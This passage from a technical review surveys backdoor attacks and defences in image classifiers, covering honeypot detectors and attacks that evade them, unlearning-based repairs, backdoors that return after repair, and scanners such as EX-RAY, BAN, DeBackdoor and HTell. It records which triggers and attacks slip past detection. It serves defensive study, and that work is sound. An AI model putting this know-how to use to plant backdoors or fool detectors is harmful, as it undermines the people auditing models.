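Shan and colleagues then made the model unlearn the trapdoor, which reduced the pattern's success rate from 99 to about 2 percent. When they computed new adversarial examples on the repaired traffic-sign model, the detector flagged only 7.42 percent of them, barely more than the 5 percent of clean pictures it flagged. The resemblance that had appeared when they planted the backdoor was almost gone.

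Adversarial examples from the repaired models rarely worked on the trapdoored ones, with success rates between 0 and 6.7 percent. Those from models that had never had a trapdoor succeeded at most 3.0 percent of the time. Shan and colleagues conclude that planting a trapdoor changes the model extensively, which would mean that it does more than add one new route to the protected label. But they give no figures for transfer between two clean models, so it isn't clear how much of the failure is due to the trapdoor.

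### Attacks that avoid the trapdoor

An attacker who knows about the defence can look for perturbations that change the label without resembling the trapdoor. Carlini (2020) did this in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, keeping to the original perturbation limit of 8 levels. The basic version of the defence detected none of the resulting adversarial examples, even when allowed a 10 percent false-alarm rate. The detector's AUC fell below 0.02, which means the adversarial examples almost always looked less like the trapdoor than clean images did.

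The attack also works without knowledge of the secret signature. The defence relies on ordinary adversarial examples resembling the trapdoor, and an attacker can use this resemblance to estimate the signature from those examples.

Shan and colleagues accept that Carlini's attacks break the basic version of their defence. They responded by checking a random selection of neurons and planting several trapdoors per label. In preliminary tests on handwritten digits, these measures reduced the success of the new attacks to around 40 percent or less, but they say much more work is needed. Carlini did not analyse the amended defence. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) also reports evading the honeypot detector, and the original team confirmed the result.

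Attacks thus fall into the planted region by default but can avoid it. The trapdoored models still had other perturbations within 8 levels that produced a wrong label, and an attack designed to avoid the trapdoor could find them. This is a serious problem for a defence that must catch attackers. It matters less when a defender is searching a suspect model for a backdoor, because the defender has no reason to avoid the trigger.

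### A backdoor that doesn't attract attacks

The plateau with a hole is more than a theoretical worry. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, built a model that has a working trapdoor for every class but gives attacks no slope towards any of them. They combined three networks: an ordinary classifier C, a network W that recognises which trapdoor is present, and a detector D that estimates the probability that there is a trapdoor at all. The output is

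M(x) = D(x)·W(x) + (1 − D(x))·C(x).

On a clean picture, D is close to 0 and the output is nearly that of C. On a picture with a trapdoor, D is close to 1 and W takes over. The model therefore meets both goals of trapdoor training. Its gradient is

∇M = D·∇W + (1 − D)·∇C + (W − C)·∇D.

If D is close to 0 and nearly flat around clean pictures, only ∇C remains, so an attack that starts from a clean picture moves as it would on the ordinary classifier. Zhang, Chang and Lee measured the gradients at 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits and found that the ordinary classifier contributed most of the gradient.

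The trigger-size inequality still holds for this model, since each trapdoor is a short path to its class. So a short path doesn't guarantee that attacks will follow it, even without the cryptography behind undetectable backdoors. But Zhang, Chang and Lee designed this model by hand, and they measured gradients at clean pictures, not where full attacks end. The detection rates in the trapdoor experiments suggest that ordinary training on poisoned pictures usually produces a gradient that attacks can follow.

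### Attractors built from slopes

Zhang, Chang and Lee propose a definition of an attractor that includes the slope. A point a is an attractor if, for every input x in some neighbourhood,

cos(∇L(x), a − x) ≥ 1 − μ,

where L is the function that guides the attack and μ is small. The gradient must therefore point almost straight at a. This is stricter than any of the four claims about target classes, and it concerns a point in the space of pictures, not a class.

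They created such points with a watermark decoder, which measures how well a picture matches each of several hidden messages. They assigned one message to each class and added the decoder's scores to the classifier's. An attack that tries to raise the score for "dog" then also strengthens the match with the message for "dog", which a detector can measure.

The decoder can change the output slightly but the gradient a lot. For example, adding 0.05·sin(100x) to a smooth function changes its value by at most 0.05 but its slope by up to 5. On handwritten digits, the cosine similarity between the gradient and the direction of the nearest attractor was above 0.8. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 percent on digits and from 90.1 to 90.0 percent on CIFAR-10.

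Untargeted PGD had fooled both original classifiers every time. With the attractors, it fooled the digit classifier on only 6.9 percent of pictures, apparently because many searches got stuck. It still fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 94.6 percent, but the detector caught essentially all of these examples at a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

Attacks that smooth the gradient did better. With a detector set to a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, PGD succeeded undetected on 0.1 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures, while a version that averages the gradient over successive steps did so on 22.5 percent. Since averaging weakens fine ripples more than broad slopes, this result supports the idea that the ripples had been steering PGD. An attacker with full access can also separate the decoder from the classifier and attack the classifier alone, so the researchers had to disguise the combination.

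*Training with Honeypots* (2026) applies the idea to language models, planting decoy answers to shape how a model fails under attack. It describes a trade-off in how realistic the decoys should be. Decoys that are too unlike real harmful answers may not influence where the attack ends, but realistic ones may be useful to the attacker.

### Repairing a model with its own adversarial examples

If a poisoned model's adversarial examples share features with its backdoor, training the model on them with correct labels should weaken the backdoor. Mu and colleagues based a repair method on this reasoning. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, worked out which adversarial examples matter most.

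Their method starts with a copy of the poisoned model and a clean set equal to 5 percent of the training data. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class. The method alternates between two steps:

1. For each clean picture, use PGD to find a perturbation that fools both the original poisoned model and the current copy, preferably into giving the same wrong label. Wei and colleagues call the result a shared adversarial example.
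2. Adjust the copy so that it classifies the clean pictures correctly and gives a low probability to the wrong label that the poisoned model assigns to the altered picture.

The penalty in the second step is −log(1 − p), where p is the copy's probability for that label. It falls from about 2.3 when p is 0.9 to about 0.1 when p is 0.1.

The training uses shared examples because a triggered picture that reaches the target class in both models is itself a shared adversarial example, provided the trigger fits within the perturbation limit. If the copy had no shared adversarial examples left, any trigger within that limit that worked on the original would fail on the copy. In practice this isn't guaranteed, because PGD finds only some of the examples and the training covers only some pictures.

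The table gives attack success rates before and after the repair for five triggers, with a tenth of the training data poisoned. The smooth pattern is a trigger without fine detail.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: before | CIFAR-10: after | Tiny ImageNet: before | Tiny ImageNet: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 95.03% | 1.53% | 100% | 0.53% |
| Blended image | 99.92% | 6.14% | 99.71% | 0.06% |
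| Input-aware pattern | 98.26% | 1.27% | 98.85% | 0.33% |
| Smooth pattern | 99.28% | 4.18% | 98.57% | 0.97% |
| Stripes | 98.27% | 1.67% | not tested | not tested |

Further training on clean pictures alone doesn't explain these reductions. Fine-pruning, which removes suspicious neurons and then retrains on clean pictures, left the blended trigger on CIFAR-10 at 99.26 percent and the smooth pattern at 98.97 percent.

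A test on Tiny ImageNet shows more directly that the choice of adversarial examples matters. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses perturbations that fool only the current copy, left success rates of 2.48 percent for the patch, 38.03 percent for the blended image and 13.68 percent for the smooth pattern. When Wei and colleagues changed only the examples, using shared ones instead, the rates fell to 0.30, 1.77 and 0.17 percent. Clean accuracy also fell, from about 46 to 37 percent, so general damage to the model could explain part of the improvement. But damage is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the full method achieved similarly low success rates with an accuracy of about 51 percent.

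I-BAU, an older method that unlearns universal perturbations, left the input-aware trigger with an attack success rate of 63.36 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.27 percent for Shared Adversarial Unlearning. This makes sense, since no single perturbation represents the input-aware trigger well.

The repair doesn't always restore the correct label. With the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, the repaired model classified 64.89 percent of triggered pictures correctly and put 6.14 percent in the target class, so about 29 percent received some other wrong label. This can happen because the method's penalty only discourages the label that the poisoned model gave. The trigger can therefore still cause errors even when the attack success rate is low.

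The method worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the warp, whose average L-infinity norm was 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. The search only allowed perturbations up to 0.2 (51 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1). This explanation seems incomplete, because a white patch on a dark background far exceeds the same limit and the method removed that backdoor. The search evidently doesn't have to reproduce the trigger if a smaller perturbation activates the same features. It may not have found such a perturbation for the larger warp.

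A difference in training data may explain another apparent conflict, with the results of Zhao and Wressnegger, whose BadNets patch still worked on every picture after adversarial training. They trained on the poisoned data, so their model kept learning to link the patch to the target class, while Wei and colleagues repaired their models with clean pictures only.

### Backdoors that return after repair

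A repaired model may ignore the trigger but still contain much of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by retraining repaired models for five passes through 1,000 pictures. The number of these pictures that carried the trigger and the target label was less than 1 percent of the number the attacker had used, or fewer than 50 for a CIFAR-10 model with 5,000 poisoned training pictures.

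One study compared five repair methods, including I-BAU, on three image datasets and four kinds of backdoor. All five methods made the attack success rate very low, but the backdoor quickly returned with retraining. For two of the best methods, the success rate after retraining averaged about 82 and 85 percent.

Clean models given the same retraining did not acquire the backdoor, so the few poisoned pictures were not enough on their own to create it. The repaired models must have kept something from the original poisoning that made relearning easier.

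Models repaired with the real trigger also kept a low success rate. In this repair, which Min and colleagues call exact purification, the defender trains on triggered pictures with correct labels. BTI-DBF, one of the methods that failed, also trains on triggered pictures, but with reconstructed triggers. This difference fits the evidence that reconstructed triggers only partly match the original. Training against a substitute can stop the original trigger from working but leave some of the backdoor's features in place. But the two procedures may differ in other ways, so the quality of the reconstruction may not be the whole explanation.

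Min and colleagues looked for the cause by mixing the weights of the poisoned and repaired models in varying proportions, which traces a straight path between them. Exact purification had moved the model further from the poisoned one along this path than the other methods. They then designed a repair that computes its updates from a model partway along the path, to push the repaired model further from the poisoned one. With this repair, the attack's success rates stayed low after retraining.

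They also tried to reactivate the backdoor without changing the repaired model's weights, by adding a perturbation of at most 16 levels to each picture. The first version also fooled clean models, so its success didn't show that a backdoor had survived, and they had to add a penalty for perturbations that fooled an exactly purified model. The retraining experiment is better evidence that a repair can leave a backdoor in place than the perturbations of Abad and colleagues. However, it measures how easily a model relearns its trigger, not which class the model assigns to adversarial examples.

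Shared Adversarial Unlearning is not among the five methods that Min and colleagues list. The low attack success rates after unlearning show that the original triggers mostly stopped working, but they don't rule out that a little retraining could restore the backdoor.

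## Clean models with close classes and backdoors without them

Trigger inversion treats an unusually short distance to one class as a sign of a backdoor. This inference fails if clean models also have such classes, or if the search doesn't find a backdoored model's target class unusually close. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) ran Neural Cleanse on networks from the second round of the TrojAI programme, where it failed in both ways. It flagged 180 of 276 networks with polygon triggers (65 percent) and 332 of 552 clean networks (60 percent). But in the original tests of Neural Cleanse, every clean network had an anomaly index below 2.

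### Close classes in clean models

Liu and colleagues use the term "natural trigger" for a pattern that nobody planted but that makes a model assign pictures to a particular class. In a clean ImageNet classifier, they found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that makes the network label 78 percent of hummingbird pictures as "junco", another small bird. The patch shows features of a junco's eyes and beak. It would cover about 1.2 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, roughly the same share as the white squares that Wang and colleagues planted.

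The TrojAI networks classify artificial traffic signs, most of which are a coloured shape with a symbol in the middle. In one clean network, two of the classes were blue octagons that differed only in the symbol, so a patch that paints one symbol over the other correctly changes the label. The same would happen with any accurate classifier. An edit that really turns a picture into one of another class must change the label, so the distance from the picture to that class is at most the size of the smallest such edit. The argument is the same as for the trigger-size inequality, with this edit in place of the trigger.

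Similarity explains why two particular classes are close, but some labels are easy to reach from almost any input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw this in the dominant labels of their universal perturbations. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) searched clean networks for the patch with the highest success rate, and the patches they found favoured one label in each dataset, such as the digit 8 for handwritten digits, class 75 for CIFAR-100 and class 11 for traffic signs. Popovic and colleagues explain that other digits are easy to alter so that they share features with an 8.

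The collections contained many separately trained networks, so a label that is close in many of them is probably close because of the data, not chance in one training run. Finding the digit 8 unusually close is therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor than finding that a normally hard-to-reach label is close.

One practical choice that makes the problem worse is how large a pattern the defender allows. The planted polygons in TrojAI's second round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a search limited to small patterns would miss many of them. ABS is a scanner that uses the behaviour of individual neurons to narrow down the possible target labels, then searches for a patch that makes the network classify pictures of one class as another. Liu and colleagues tried ABS with different size limits, and at 3,200 pixels it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

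The other choice is how many pictures the search uses. TrojAI's fourth round provided only 2 to 5 clean pictures, down from 10 to 20 in earlier rounds, and ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean networks in its search for polygons. As in the pairwise searches with eight pictures per class, a pattern that has to work on only a few pictures can be small even if the network has no backdoor.

### How EX-RAY tells natural features from planted ones

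Since size doesn't separate natural triggers from planted ones, Liu and colleagues compare what the patterns do inside the network. A natural trigger should add or suppress the features that distinguish the two classes anyway. A planted trigger should mostly work through other features. EX-RAY takes a pattern that another scanner has found, one that moves pictures of class V into class T, and tests it in four steps:

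1. Record the network's features for clean pictures of both classes, at a layer near the output.
2. Find the smallest set of features that swaps the labels when exchanged. Copying these features from T pictures to V pictures must produce the label T, and copying them the other way must produce V.
3. Do the same with the V pictures and copies of them that carry the pattern.
4. Compare the two sets. If they overlap enough, treat the pattern as natural.

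Each set is a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for every feature, because the method can also mix a feature's values from two pictures. The pattern counts as natural if

sum(min(M₁, M₂)) > β · min(sum(M₁), sum(M₂)),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose that ten features separate the two classes, eight separate the pictures with and without the pattern, and six are in both sets. The overlap is 6/8, or 0.75, so a threshold of 0.5 would make the pattern natural. With only one shared feature, the overlap would be 0.125 and the alarm would stand. A further check also accepts a pattern as natural if each set can do the other's job with more than 80 percent accuracy, even if the sets have few features in common.

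The exchange has to work in both directions because a pattern can change a label by hiding features of V instead of adding features of T. For polygon triggers in the second round, the full method caught 198 backdoored networks, while a version that only copied features from T pictures to V pictures caught 157. Each raised 19 false alarms.

The table shows what happened when EX-RAY checked the alarms that ABS had raised.

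| TrojAI round and trigger | Backdoored networks flagged by ABS | Still flagged after EX-RAY | Clean networks flagged by ABS | Still flagged after EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
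| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

In the first row, the share of flagged networks that had a backdoor rose from 54 to 91 percent, but 56 more backdoors were missed. With Neural Cleanse as the scanner, EX-RAY reduced false alarms from 332 to 73 and detections from 180 to 127. In the fourth round, adding EX-RAY to ABS raised the AUC from 0.549 to 0.902 on IARPA's test set, for which Liu and colleagues didn't know which networks had backdoors.

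These results show that most close classes in clean networks are close because of features the classes really have. But EX-RAY can't always distinguish this natural similarity from a backdoor. In one clean network, two signs were so alike that a patch of seemingly arbitrary pixels switched the label. The patch had none of the features that distinguish the signs, so EX-RAY kept the false alarm. In a backdoored network, the trigger was a red polygon and the two classes differed mainly in whether their borders were red or white, so EX-RAY dismissed the trigger as a natural feature.

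A small repair experiment also suggests that planted triggers are easier to remove than natural ones, presumably because the network doesn't need them for its ordinary task. Liu and colleagues took five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and trained each to ignore the smallest patterns the scanner could find. The average pattern size started at 25.8 for natural triggers and 19 for planted ones, which would be hard to tell apart by size. Repair raised the average to 60.2 for natural triggers and 97 for planted ones. The clean networks lost 2.8 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the backdoored networks.

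### Triggers that work before any poisoning

Some attacks give misleading results because of the trigger itself. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) examines attacks on distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". Some of these attacks optimise a trigger against a clean network before training the backdoor. A fixed pattern optimised until a clean network returns the target label on most pictures is a targeted universal perturbation, so it may work with little contribution from the backdoor.

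Wang and Zhao tested this by giving clean networks pictures with triggers added. They re-implemented one of the attacks, ADBA, because its code was not public.

| Trigger and images | Success on the clean teacher | Success on the backdoored teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 94.41% | 97.64% |
| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 1.18% | 90.09% |
| Faint pattern from *BackWeak*, CIFAR-10 | 4.89% | 99.97% |
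| Faint pattern from *BackWeak*, ImageNet-50 | 5.76% | 99.92% |

On CIFAR-10, the ADBA trigger worked almost as well before the poisoning as after it. In the clean network, the distance from most pictures to the target class was already no larger than the trigger. The backdoor may still have brought the class closer, but the trigger's success rate can't be used to tell whether it did.

By contrast, the same attack's trigger was weak on clean networks for ImageNet-50, a set of photographs in 50 classes. Wang and Zhao attribute this to the larger images. The trigger succeeded 90 percent of the time after poisoning, but that isn't good evidence of a backdoor. The poisoned teacher's accuracy on clean pictures had fallen from 74 to 27 percent, and the trigger raised the share of pictures given the target label by only about 18 percentage points. The damaged network must have given most pictures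 that label even without the trigger.

A trigger's effect on clean networks depends on how much the attacker lets it change each pixel value when optimising it. In another test on CIFAR-10, using a simplified version of an attack called SCAR, a trigger that could change each value by up to 8/255 raised the target class's share of a clean network's predictions by 14 percentage points. With limits of 16/255, 24/255 and 32/255, the share rose by 70, 88 and 90 points.

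By contrast, a plain white square of 5 by 5 pixels raised the target's share by only 0.59 points on a clean network, yet it worked on 98.50 percent of pictures after the backdoor training. This agrees with the evidence from the Neural Cleanse experiments, where target labels were chosen at random, that poisoning creates the short path when the trigger is an ordinary patch. Experiments with optimised triggers need an extra baseline, the success of the same trigger on clean networks, before researchers can attribute an attractor to the backdoor.

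### Backdoors that the search misses

Neural Cleanse can detect a backdoor only if one small pattern moves pictures from most classes into the target class and most other classes lack such a pattern. Different triggers break different parts of this condition. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested five triggers on CIFAR-10, with 20 networks per trigger on each of three architectures. The table combines the results for the three architectures and includes the paper's own method, also called BAN, which looks for the backdoor inside the network.

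| Trigger | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by BAN |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 56 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Blended image | 59 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| WaNet | 34 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| BPP | 9 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Input-aware pattern | 0 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| None (clean networks) | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The high score for blended images is surprising because a blend changes the whole picture, so a mask covering it would be large. The search must have found smaller patterns with the same effect, as it did for some of the larger white squares. A backdoor with a large trigger can therefore still be detected.

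Input-aware triggers don't rely on one pattern that works on many pictures. Neural Cleanse found none of these backdoors, and it also flagged 0 of 15 in the comparison with Universal Soldier by Xu and colleagues. But Iwahana and colleagues found short feature-space vectors for such networks, which suggests that a shared path may well exist in a form that a mask and pattern represent badly.

Warps and colour changes don't meet the requirement of a small size in pixels. A warp that shifts the edge between a black and a white area by one pixel changes the pixels along that edge by 255 levels, although a person may not notice. BPP's coarser colours change pixels by different amounts in different pictures. Neural Cleanse found just over half of the warps and few of the BPP backdoors. Liu and colleagues didn't test Neural Cleanse on the Instagram-style filters because it isn't designed for them.

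In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100, BPP's target class received by far the largest share of untargeted attacks. The networks and images differed from those in the BAN tests, but the contrast suggests that Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor even when attacks tend to lead to its target class.

Comparisons with other models and classes are less informative when the trigger is already a universal perturbation. If a clean network has patterns of the same size for many labels, a short distance to the target class is not unusual. The rise from 94.41 to 97.64 percent for the ADBA trigger shows how small the visible effect of poisoning can be. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines faint optimised patterns with a backdoor for each of 1,000 classes, so no ordinary classes remain for comparison.

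A search that pools pictures from all classes can miss a backdoor that works only on some of them. Xu and colleagues tested an attack called SSDT, whose triggers vary from picture to picture and work only on chosen source classes. Neural Cleanse and three other inversion methods, two of which don't search in pixels alone, each flagged 0 of 20 networks. These results don't show whether the varying triggers or the limit on source classes caused the misses. The experiments in *L-RED* suggest that the limit alone can be enough, since pooling all classes with equal weights missed most of the single-source backdoors.

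### Adversarially trained models

Adversarial training should help trigger inversion, because it makes ordinary classes harder to reach with small perturbations. The target class should then stand out more clearly if the trigger still works after training, which depends on the attack.

Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), found that adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor. They added a small sticker to 5 percent of the training pictures, all from the target class, so every label stayed correct. Such attacks are usually weak because the pictures already look like their class, so the network can learn them without using the sticker.

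| Images | Attack success: ordinary training | Attack success: adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

To explain this, Weng and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks rely partly on fine details that predict the label but that an attack can easily alter. Adversarial training makes these details useless, so the network depends more on features that survive small perturbations, such as a sticker that appears only on pictures of the target class.

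They also repaired the networks with the patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered. For a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, the repair reduced the attack success rate from 99.7 to 39.3 percent in ordinary networks and from 92.7 to 1.2 percent in adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet, the rates after repair were 39.8 and 4.0 percent, respectively. The pattern recovered from the adversarially trained ImageNet network also partly resembled the watermark. These results fit the expectation that adversarial training makes the trigger easier to find. However, the ordinary networks were trained on poisoned pictures with wrong labels and the adversarially trained ones on poisoned pictures with correct labels, which could account for part of the improvement.

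IARPA introduced adversarial training in TrojAI's third round to push the classes apart and suppress natural triggers. Liu and colleagues report that ABS had a lower false-alarm rate in that round than in the second, though the rate was still high when they allowed large patterns. In their main test, which limited patterns to 900 pixels in the second round and 1,600 in the third, ABS's polygon search flagged about 40 percent of clean networks in both rounds.

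Zhao and Wressnegger later found that their blended and warping triggers mostly did not survive adversarial training, which limits the conclusion about stronger backdoors. Weng and colleagues had found that adversarial training made a watermark on CIFAR-10 more effective, raising it from 84.2 to 90.9 percent. The two studies used different labels and patterns, so both results can be right. Adversarial training seems to make the target class stand out only when the trigger is a feature that the training perturbations can't erase.

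### Looking for closeness inside the network

If a trigger is large in pixels but produces a simple change in the network's features, a defender can search the features instead. BAN goes a step further and also alters the network. Xu and colleagues expect the neurons behind a backdoor to send pictures to the target class when disturbed, whereas disturbing other neurons should spread the errors over all classes. The method has three steps:

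1. Use PGD to change the network's weights and biases by small proportions so that it makes as many errors as possible on clean pictures. A limit of 0.3, for example, lets a weight of 2.0 become anything from 1.4 to 2.6.
2. In the unaltered network, find a mask that separates the features needed for correct labels from the rest.
3. Run the altered network with only the remaining features and check whether its errors pile up in one class.

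For features g(x) and a mask m, the second step minimises

L(m·g(x)) − L((1 − m)·g(x)) + λ·|m|,

where L is the loss for the correct label when the final layer receives only those features. The first term rewards a mask that keeps useful features, the second rewards leaving out features that lead to errors, and the penalty keeps the mask small.

The penalty is important. BTI-DBF, an earlier method that searches in feature space, separated features without it, and Xu and colleagues found that its mask tended to keep everything. On one architecture, BTI-DBF detected 19 of 20 networks with input-aware triggers and all 20 with BPP, but only 5 of 20 with patches and none with blended images. Adding the penalty raised detection to 18 for patches and 20 for blended images.

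Measurements of the features left out by the mask help explain why patches were harder. In a BadNets network, these features alone still mostly described the picture, so the backdoor barely showed. They gave an average loss of 0.26, which corresponds to a probability of about 77 percent for the correct label. In a WaNet network, the leftover features led to errors, with a loss of 2.34, or a probability of about 10 percent.

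The order is reversed in pixels, where Neural Cleanse finds patches easily and warps poorly. It agrees with the results of Iwahana and colleagues, who found the shortest feature vectors, relative to the other classes, in networks with WaNet and input-aware backdoors. Measuring distance in features instead of pixels can therefore help detect one group of triggers but miss another. BAN caught both groups, as the table of the five triggers shows, and flagged all 20 SSDT networks. But its score shows that small changes to the weights can activate the backdoor, not how far a picture is from the target class.

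### Searching for success instead of size

Popovic and colleagues test whether any trigger of a plausible kind sends nearly all pictures to one class, instead of comparing sizes. Their method, DeBackdoor, searches a family of triggers, such as patches up to a given size, faint blends or warps, for the one with the highest success rate. It treats a rate above 95 percent as a sign of a backdoor.

The success rate itself is a poor guide for a search. With 20 pictures it moves in steps of 5 percentage points, and most small improvements to a trigger change no label at all. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smooth score. For each picture, δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class, and the score is the average of

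1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)).

With λ = 10, a picture contributes 0.02 if the target class trails by 0.4, 0.27 if it trails by 0.1, and 0.73 if it leads by 0.1. The search can therefore detect that a trigger is improving before any label changes.

The search makes random changes to the trigger and keeps those that raise the score. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it leave a poor solution with no better neighbours. This procedure, called simulated annealing, needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients, so it also works on a model whose weights the defender can't see.

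Searching among warps avoids the problem with measuring size in pixels. For networks with WaNet backdoors, the average score of the best warp was at least 99.8 percent on each of three image collections. For clean networks, it was 28.8 percent on CIFAR-10, 46.9 percent on traffic signs and 48.1 percent on handwritten digits. The AUC was 1.00 on all three. However, the defender had a hint, because the search used the kind of warp and the grid sizes described in *WaNet*. The search could still miss a trigger outside the chosen families.

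DeBackdoor also found backdoors from LIRA, an attack that trains a network to generate faint noise for each picture. Popovic and colleagues searched for a single fixed noise pattern and reached average scores of 75.0 to 98.6 percent on backdoored networks, compared with 10.2 to 16.0 percent on clean ones. They conclude that the backdoored networks had learned fixed triggers as a by-product of the varying ones. This is further evidence that backdoors with per-picture triggers can have shared paths. The AUC was again 1.00, but because the average on CIFAR-10 was 75.0 percent, the fixed threshold of 95 percent would miss at least some of these networks.

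The anomaly index works only if most classes are normal, but an all-to-all backdoor can make every class a target. Judging each class by itself also avoids this problem. DeBackdoor handles all-to-all backdoors by searching with images from one source class at a time, and it perfectly separated clean from backdoored networks for both WaNet and LIRA.

The method still depends on distance, through the limit on trigger size in each family. For handwritten digits, Popovic and colleagues had to allow patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels on images of 28 by 28. A patch that large can change the digit itself. In clean networks, the most effective patches were concentrated in the middle of the image, and their success rate could approach 100 percent. The AUC for patch backdoors was 0.9 on the digits, compared with 1.0 on the other three datasets, and all the incorrect target class predictions were for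 the digit 8.

### Random probes and current benchmarks

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) present HTell, a detector that needs no pictures or triggers, in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*. A classifier consists of a backbone, which turns a picture into features, and a short final part called the head, which turns the features into class scores. HTell feeds random numbers into the head as if they were features. For most architectures, it then averages the probability that each class receives and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold.

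A single-layer head shows why this can work. The score of class k is w(k)·h + b(k), where h is the vector of features. If every feature is a random number between 0 and 1, the average score is half the sum of the class's weights plus b(k). If ten classes have equal average scores and poisoning raises the sum of the target's weights by 4, the target's average score rises by 2. With every class at its average score, the target's probability is then about 45 percent instead of 10.

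Random probes measure how much of the feature space the head assigns to a class, not how near that region is to the features of real pictures. A class could have a huge region far from every picture, or a thin one close to most of them. HTell's results are therefore evidence that poisoning often enlarges the target's region, which could happen without shortening the path from clean pictures.

In their main test, Yu and colleagues ran HTell on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and TinyImageNet. It identified 99.03 percent of the backdoored networks and raised false alarms on 2.11 percent of the clean ones, taking an average of 12.69 milliseconds per network. They compared HTell with other detectors on a smaller set of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks.

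| Detector | What it examines | Backdoored networks detected | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | Response of the head to random probes | 98.96% | 1.72% |
| BARBIE | Optimised features inside the network | 87.85% | 59.05% |
| DQ | Average weights in the final layer | 57.78% | 15.51% |
| FeatureRE | Triggers in feature space | 44.0% | 11.64% |
| MM-BD | Largest lead each class can reach | 35.1% | 19.4% |

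BARBIE had an easier task than the others because it only has to detect that a network has a backdoor, not identify the target class. Neural Cleanse detected all backdoors on handwritten digits but only 53 to 61 percent on the other three datasets. (The paper's overall figure of 47.19 percent can't be right if the lowest of the four results is 52.78.) Many of the triggers were not patches, so these results agree with the BAN experiments, in which Neural Cleanse found 158 of 300 backdoors.

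Neural Cleanse's false alarm rate varies far more from study to study. It flagged none of the 60 clean networks in the BAN tests, 0 to 18 percent of those in the four collections here, and 60 percent of those in TrojAI's second round. The TrojAI signs often differ only in a small symbol, so similar classes probably explain much of this range, although the studies also used different thresholds.

HTell remained accurate against two attacks designed to make backdoors harder to detect, identifying 87 of 88 backdoored networks and wrongly flagging 3 of 88 clean ones. When attackers poisoned 10 percent of the training data, it caught all 16 ResNet-18 networks and all 16 ResNet-50 networks. When they poisoned only 1 percent, it caught 14 and 13.

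The detector also has to be tuned for each architecture. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the type of random numbers, the statistic and the threshold. A defender who has only one unfamiliar network can't do this, but DeBackdoor and Neural Cleanse need only the suspect model and some clean pictures.

When backdoors are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than correct detections. In a public collection where one model in a thousand has a backdoor, a rate of 2.11 percent would produce about 21 false alarms for every backdoor HTell detects.
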